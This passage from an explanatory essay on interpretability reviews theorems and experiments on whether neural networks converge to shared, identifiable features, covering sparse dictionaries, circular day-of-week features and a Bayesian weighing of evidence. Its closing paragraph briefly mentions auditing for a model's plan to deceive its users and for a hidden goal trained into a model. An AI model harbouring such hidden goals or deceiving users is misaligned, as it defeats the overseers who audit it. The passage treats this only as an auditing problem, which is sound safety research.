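3. If both matrices are invertible, $\mathbf{h}_A(x) = D_A^{-1}D_B\,\mathbf{h}_B(x)$. The matrix $D_A^{-1}D_B$ does not depend on the text, so one linear map relates the two models for all inputs.

Each log ratio is a linear measurement of the hidden vector, and enough of them determine it. In a made-up example with two neurons, model B has the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1), and some text gives it the hidden vector (1, 2), so the log ratios are 1 and 2. If model A has the differences (2, 0) and (1, 1), the only hidden vector that gives the same log ratios is (0.5, 1.5).

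The matrices can be invertible only if there are more possible outputs than neurons. GPT-2 easily meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens and layers of roughly a thousand neurons. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 neurons in its last hidden layer has only nine independent differences between its outputs, so they determine a nine-dimensional part of the representation.

Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA to compare four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. As they expected, the models' last layers were much more alike than three earlier layers were. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because the four models have layers of different widths and don't give the same probabilities as each other.

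Like a rotation, an invertible linear map sends a sum of feature directions in one model to the sum of the corresponding directions in the other, and it doesn't single out any particular set of directions. It can also change distances, which a rotation preserves.

### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Real models never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can give arbitrarily close probabilities and still have very different representations. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another.

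In their construction, a model with two neurons places its inputs in clusters around a circle, one cluster per label, and each label's output vector points at that label's cluster. A second model has the same clusters in a different order. Both models choose the right label, and lengthening the output vectors makes the models more certain. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the two representations never rose above 0.001.

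This is possible because the proof by Roeder and colleagues uses the log ratios of all outputs, including very improbable ones, which barely affect the divergence. Suppose both models give "Berlin" a probability of 99.99 per cent. One might give "Paris" ten times the probability of "banana", while the other does the reverse. Their output distributions would be almost identical, but the log ratio of "Paris" to "banana" would be very different.

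Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers whose representations they had limited to two neurons. In one training run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another, between the cars and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, but the divergence between their outputs was 1.13, so they performed about equally well without producing nearly equal outputs. Two neurons are also an extreme case, because ten clusters can all be equally far apart in nine dimensions, and reordering their centres is then just a rotation.

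Closeness on a stricter measure, based on how much the log probabilities vary, does guarantee similar representations. If two models are within $\varepsilon$ of each other on this measure, their representations differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1, where $M$ is the number of neurons. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0001. In small experiments, wider networks came closer on both measures, so training may favour similar representations more than the guarantee suggests.

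### Inner layers

Auditors mostly study layers before the last one, and the theorem about equal outputs does not cover those layers. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to them. If the later layers preserved all distances, the distances between inner vectors would equal the distances between outputs. Two models with the same outputs would then have the same inner distances, so a rigid transformation (a rotation, possibly with a reflection or shift) would map one set of inner vectors onto the other.

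Real layers do distort distances. Suppose the later layers stretch or shrink the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most $1+L$. The inner vectors of the two models then match, after a rigid transformation, with an error of at most

$$c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2},$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on $L$. The square root makes the guarantee weaken quickly. It is about 0.14 for a distortion of 1 per cent and 0.46 for one of 10 per cent.

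The theorem also assumes unlimited data, perfect training, and an objective whose best solutions all have the same outputs. Nelson and colleagues consider the distortion the main weakness because it is hard to measure in practice. They argue that common techniques such as weight decay and residual layers keep it low, but this may not hold for language models. Predicting the next word often means ignoring most of what distinguishes two texts, and layers that discard a difference shrink the corresponding distance to almost nothing.

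Even a perfect rigid match doesn't determine the axes. To find them, Nelson and colleagues use independent component analysis (ICA). It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then looks for the directions along which they are least normally distributed. This is because a mixture of independent quantities is usually closer to normal than the quantities themselves. If this works, it determines the components except for their order and signs. It fails if the activations look normal in every direction. It also gives at most one component per neuron, so it can't recover all the features when there are more features than neurons, as in superposition.

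They tested this on pairs of pretrained models with the same design and training data, except that one pair of autoencoders differed in size. They fitted the rigid and linear maps using matching inputs, but ran ICA on each model separately. The errors are fractions of the largest distance between any two vectors. The last column shows how far ICA closed the gap in error between reordering the neurons and fitting a rigid transformation.

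| Pair | Reordering | Rigid | Linear | ICA | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |
| Masked autoencoders, one pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, another pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |

ICA found some common axes in every pair, but it found the least overlap in the language model. For Pythia and ResNet, Nelson and colleagues used the last hidden layer, so they have not yet tested the theorem on a language model's inner layers. They also measured the errors on the same data they used for fitting. For the autoencoders, allowing the map to stretch the space cut the error by more than half. A linear map has more freedom to fit than a rigid one, but the drop still suggests that the models differ by more than a rigid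 transformation.

### Agreeing with each other and being right

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run produces the same one, and structurally identifiable if every run recovers the true causes of the data. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but runs can agree without recovering the true causes.

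Showing that a model recovers the causes of its data requires assumptions about both the world and the model. Nelson and colleagues prove that autoencoders do so if they reconstruct their inputs perfectly, the causes are independent and not normally distributed, and the process that turns causes into data roughly preserves distances. A white square sliding across a black picture meets this last condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is.

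Adding ICA to an ordinary autoencoder worked well on computer-generated scenes with known causes. In one dataset, it raised the score for how far each component depends on a single cause from 0.34 to 0.79. On real photographs of a robotics set-up, it raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44. ICA assumes that the causes are independent, which would be harder to defend for text, where tennis and England appear together more often than they would by chance.

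Klindt and colleagues rely on a related theorem for image classifiers, in which the representation is a linear function of the hidden causes. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes there are as many causes as dimensions in the representation. In superposition there are more causes than dimensions, so the theorem can't by itself justify looking for superposed features.

Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research*, think such theorems could explain the Platonic representation hypothesis. Many training objectives are versions of the same classification loss, so they might have the same solution. But most of the proofs assume infinite data and completed training, and some describe the data unrealistically. For example, one analysis of a popular image method assumes that the causes of the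 data are spread evenly over a sphere, and can't account for the heavy cropping the method relies on.

### When a sparse code has only one solution

Even if two representations differ by a linear map, sparsity might determine the individual features. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that it does under certain conditions. Their theorem, like the later one by Peng and colleagues, concerns vectors of the form $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and at most $k$ entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are nonzero.

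With $k = 1$, every vector lies on one of $m$ lines, one for each feature. Any dictionary of $m$ directions that uses one direction per vector must include a direction along each line, so the features are determined except for their order and scale. With $k = 2$, each vector lies on a plane spanned by two features. Headlines about tennis and England fill one plane, and headlines about tennis and finals fill another. The two planes intersect along the tennis direction.

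Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, require a set of combinations in which each feature is the only one shared by all the combinations that contain it. This condition fails if "golden retriever" never occurs without "dog". Every combination that contains "golden retriever" then also contains "dog", so their intersection is a plane instead of a line. As a result, we can't distinguish a "golden retriever" direction from the same direction with some "dog" added using the data alone.

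The other conditions are:

- **No ambiguous codes.** Two different sparse codes must never give the same vector.
- **A dictionary of about the right size.** Some excess is tolerable. Garfinkle and Hillar describe a case in which 100 features occur ten at a time, in combinations that form the rows and columns of a 10-by-10 grid. A dictionary with 110 entries would still have to contain at least 90 of the true features.
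- **Little noise.** If the noise is small enough, the errors in the recovered directions are at most proportional to it.
- **Enough data.** One of Hillar and Sommer's guarantees needs $k+1$ examples of every possible combination. With 32,768 features, only three of them active at a time, that is about 23 trillion examples. Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of that size on 8 billion tokens. The guarantee gives a sufficient number, though, and far fewer may be enough.

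Together with the theorem about equal outputs, these results give a case in which convergence would lead to shared features. If $\mathbf{h}_B = D\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{h}_A = T\mathbf{h}_B$ for some invertible matrix $T$, then

$$\mathbf{h}_A = (TD)\mathbf{z}.$$

Both models have the same sparse code $\mathbf{z}$, even if $T$ stretches the space so that distances don't match. If the code is unique, any method that finds a code this sparse in a dictionary of this size will find the same features in both models. However, this argument assumes that model B has sparse features, and convergence only implies that model A has them too.

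Real activations probably break some of the conditions. Many concepts imply others, as golden retrievers imply dogs, and nobody knows how many features a model has. Sparse autoencoders also leave a substantial part of the activations unexplained, which amounts to a lot of noise. The number of dimensions is a smaller problem. In a standard estimate that Klindt and colleagues use, recovering $K$ active features out of $N$ takes about $K\log(N/K)$ dimensions, up to a constant factor. For 50 active features out of 100,000, that is about 380, and many language models have layers of 4,096 neurons.

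Even if the code is unique, a sparse autoencoder may not find it. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that the autoencoder's simple encoder can't always recover the best code, and suggest this is one reason features differ between training runs.

### The same behaviour with different internals

How strongly does a network's behaviour constrain its inner layers? Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answered this exactly for networks with two linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix $W_1$ and then by $W_2$. The second layer can undo any invertible map $Q$ of the hidden layer:

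$$W_2W_1 = (W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1).$$

The hidden layer can take almost any form. Braun and colleagues picked a solution in which the vectors for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, and the network still sorted the items correctly into a hierarchy.

Other constraints narrow the possible representations. Requiring the weights to be as small as possible made the similarities between hidden vectors the same in every solution, so solutions differed only by a rotation or reflection. Requiring resistance to noise in the weights also forced the representation to reflect the task, but requiring resistance to noise in the inputs or good performance on new data did not.

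A chain of two weights shows why noise in the weights matters. The weights 2 and 3 multiply an input by 6, and so do 600 and 0.01. If each weight drifts up by 0.01, the first pair multiplies the input by about 6.05, but the second multiplies it by about 12. Braun and colleagues found that the same principles hold in simulations of non-linear networks. This suggests that some of the observed similarity between models comes from how training affects the weights, and that the similarity would be weaker under a different training method.

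*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a simpler construction that works for any network. It extends a representation with information that the later layers ignore. The model's behaviour stays exactly the same, but a probe can now read the extra information. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the output vectors span the whole space, so every direction affects the output. Nobody has shown that a language model's inner layers satisfy a similar condition.

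In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared two small networks that draw nearly identical pictures of a skull by computing the colour of each pixel from its coordinates. People had bred the first network on a website over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked, and changing single weights in it can open the skull's mouth or close an eye. Kumar and colleagues trained the second with ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull. Its internals were what they call fractured and entangled, and changing single weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

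The two skull networks came from very different processes, so they don't show that two networks trained by gradient descent would differ. Two such networks could even share the same fractured internals. They would then have converged, but not on the neat features that interpretability researchers hope for.

### Features that take up a plane

Models could also converge on features that aren't single directions, such as a circle representing the days of the week. Joshua Engels and colleagues described this circle in 2024. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days after Monday, and showed that changing the position on the circle changed the answer. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if it can't be split into parts that either are independent or never occur together.

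Day number $d$ has roughly the position

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right),$$

with Monday at 0. Starting from Tuesday would turn the axes by a seventh of a circle and describe the same points equally well, so the plane has no correct pair of axes. Two models could share the circle perfectly without sharing any one-dimensional feature within it.

A sparse autoencoder might not reveal this. It could use seven latents in the plane, one for each day, so that each day activates a single latent. That would be a unique sparse code in the sense of Hillar and Sommer, and it might recur in every model. But it would hide how a model could do the arithmetic. Moving forward two days is a rotation by two-sevenths of a full turn, whatever the starting day, and a list of seven separate latents does not show that rule.

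If some of these circles are more than a by-product of compressing one-dimensional features, the most we could hope for is a canonical list of subspaces, only some of which could be single directions.

### How far each kind of evidence should move the odds

The argument from convergence treats similarity between models as evidence for canonical features. How good this evidence is depends on how likely the similarity would be without them. Let C be the hypothesis that capable models compute with a common list of sparse linear features. Let T be the hypothesis that shared training has made their representations similar, but that there is no such list. For any evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

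$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(T\mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(T)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid T)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

Similarity measures that ignore rotation provide little evidence for canonical linear features, because they give the same score whether or not the shared geometry is built from definite features. A high score can favour canonical features only if common features make a shared geometry more likely than common training does. There is little reason to expect a big difference, especially since models with the same features can score low.

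Matched features are better evidence. If activations had no preferred directions, two separately trained dictionaries would learn different axes, as in the clock-face example, and would rarely match. A match means that something favors the same direction in both models. The cause could be a common list of features, but it could also be the sparsity penalty acting on statistics that both models learned from the same text. Latents for single tokens are therefore weak evidence, because they also appear in untrained networks.

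The probabilities in this table are rough guesses, meant only to show how the reasoning works:

| Evidence | If C | If T | Ratio | C, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High CKA or neighbour overlap | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 54% |
| A rotation that transfers facts | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Matching latents for a single token | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 56% |
| Matching latents for an abstract concept, stable across seeds | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% |

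Repeating a weak test on models trained on the same web text adds little evidence, because the results are not independent. Once the first pair has scored high, hypothesis T also predicts that the rest will. Ten results with a likelihood ratio of 7/6 each would multiply to 4.7 only if they were independent.

Failed matches also affect the odds. Using the figures in the last row, a failed match has a probability of 0.4 under C and 0.8 under T, so each one halves the odds of C over T. If researchers tested ten concepts and found four matches and six failures, the combined ratio would be $3^4 \times 0.5^6$, or about 1.3, even if the tests were independent. A study that reported only the four matches would appear to raise the odds by a factor of 81. The share of features that match therefore matters more than how similar the matching features are.

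The most informative test would make matches unlikely under T. Researchers could train models on data with as little in common as possible, extract features with different methods and dictionary sizes, and decide in advance which concepts to look for. If abstract features still matched, shared text or the sparsity penalty could not easily explain it. Failures to match would also be informative, although in theory imperfect tools could cause some of them even if canonical features exist.

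### Whether auditors need to know the cause

An auditor might reply that it doesn't matter whether shared features come from the structure of the world, from Common Crawl or from weight decay. If the models that companies deploy share features, labels from one will work on another.

For many purposes this is right. Someone who wants to know whether a model is processing text about chess needs a direction that works in that model. They can test the direction on labelled examples and by intervening on it, and neither test depends on whether "chess" is atomic or whether every possible model would have it. The low transfer rates for some concepts and models are a practical problem, but auditors can measure them.

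Why features recur across models matters when auditors rely on them in cases they have not tested. If the features recur because capable models need them, they should survive a change of training data or method. If they recur because companies train on the same web pages in much the same way, a model trained largely on synthetic text, or with a new objective, might not have them. Auditors can detect this by checking the match again for each new model, but that requires some of the work that shared features were supposed to save.

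Some claims also require more than shared features. The claim that a latent tracks chess concerns only one direction, but showing that nothing in a model represents a plan to deceive its users requires a complete list of what the model represents. Models could share thousands of useful features without such a list existing. A hidden goal that a developer trained into one model is also the kind of feature that other models would lack, which is why Wu and Che look for such goals in a second dictionary.
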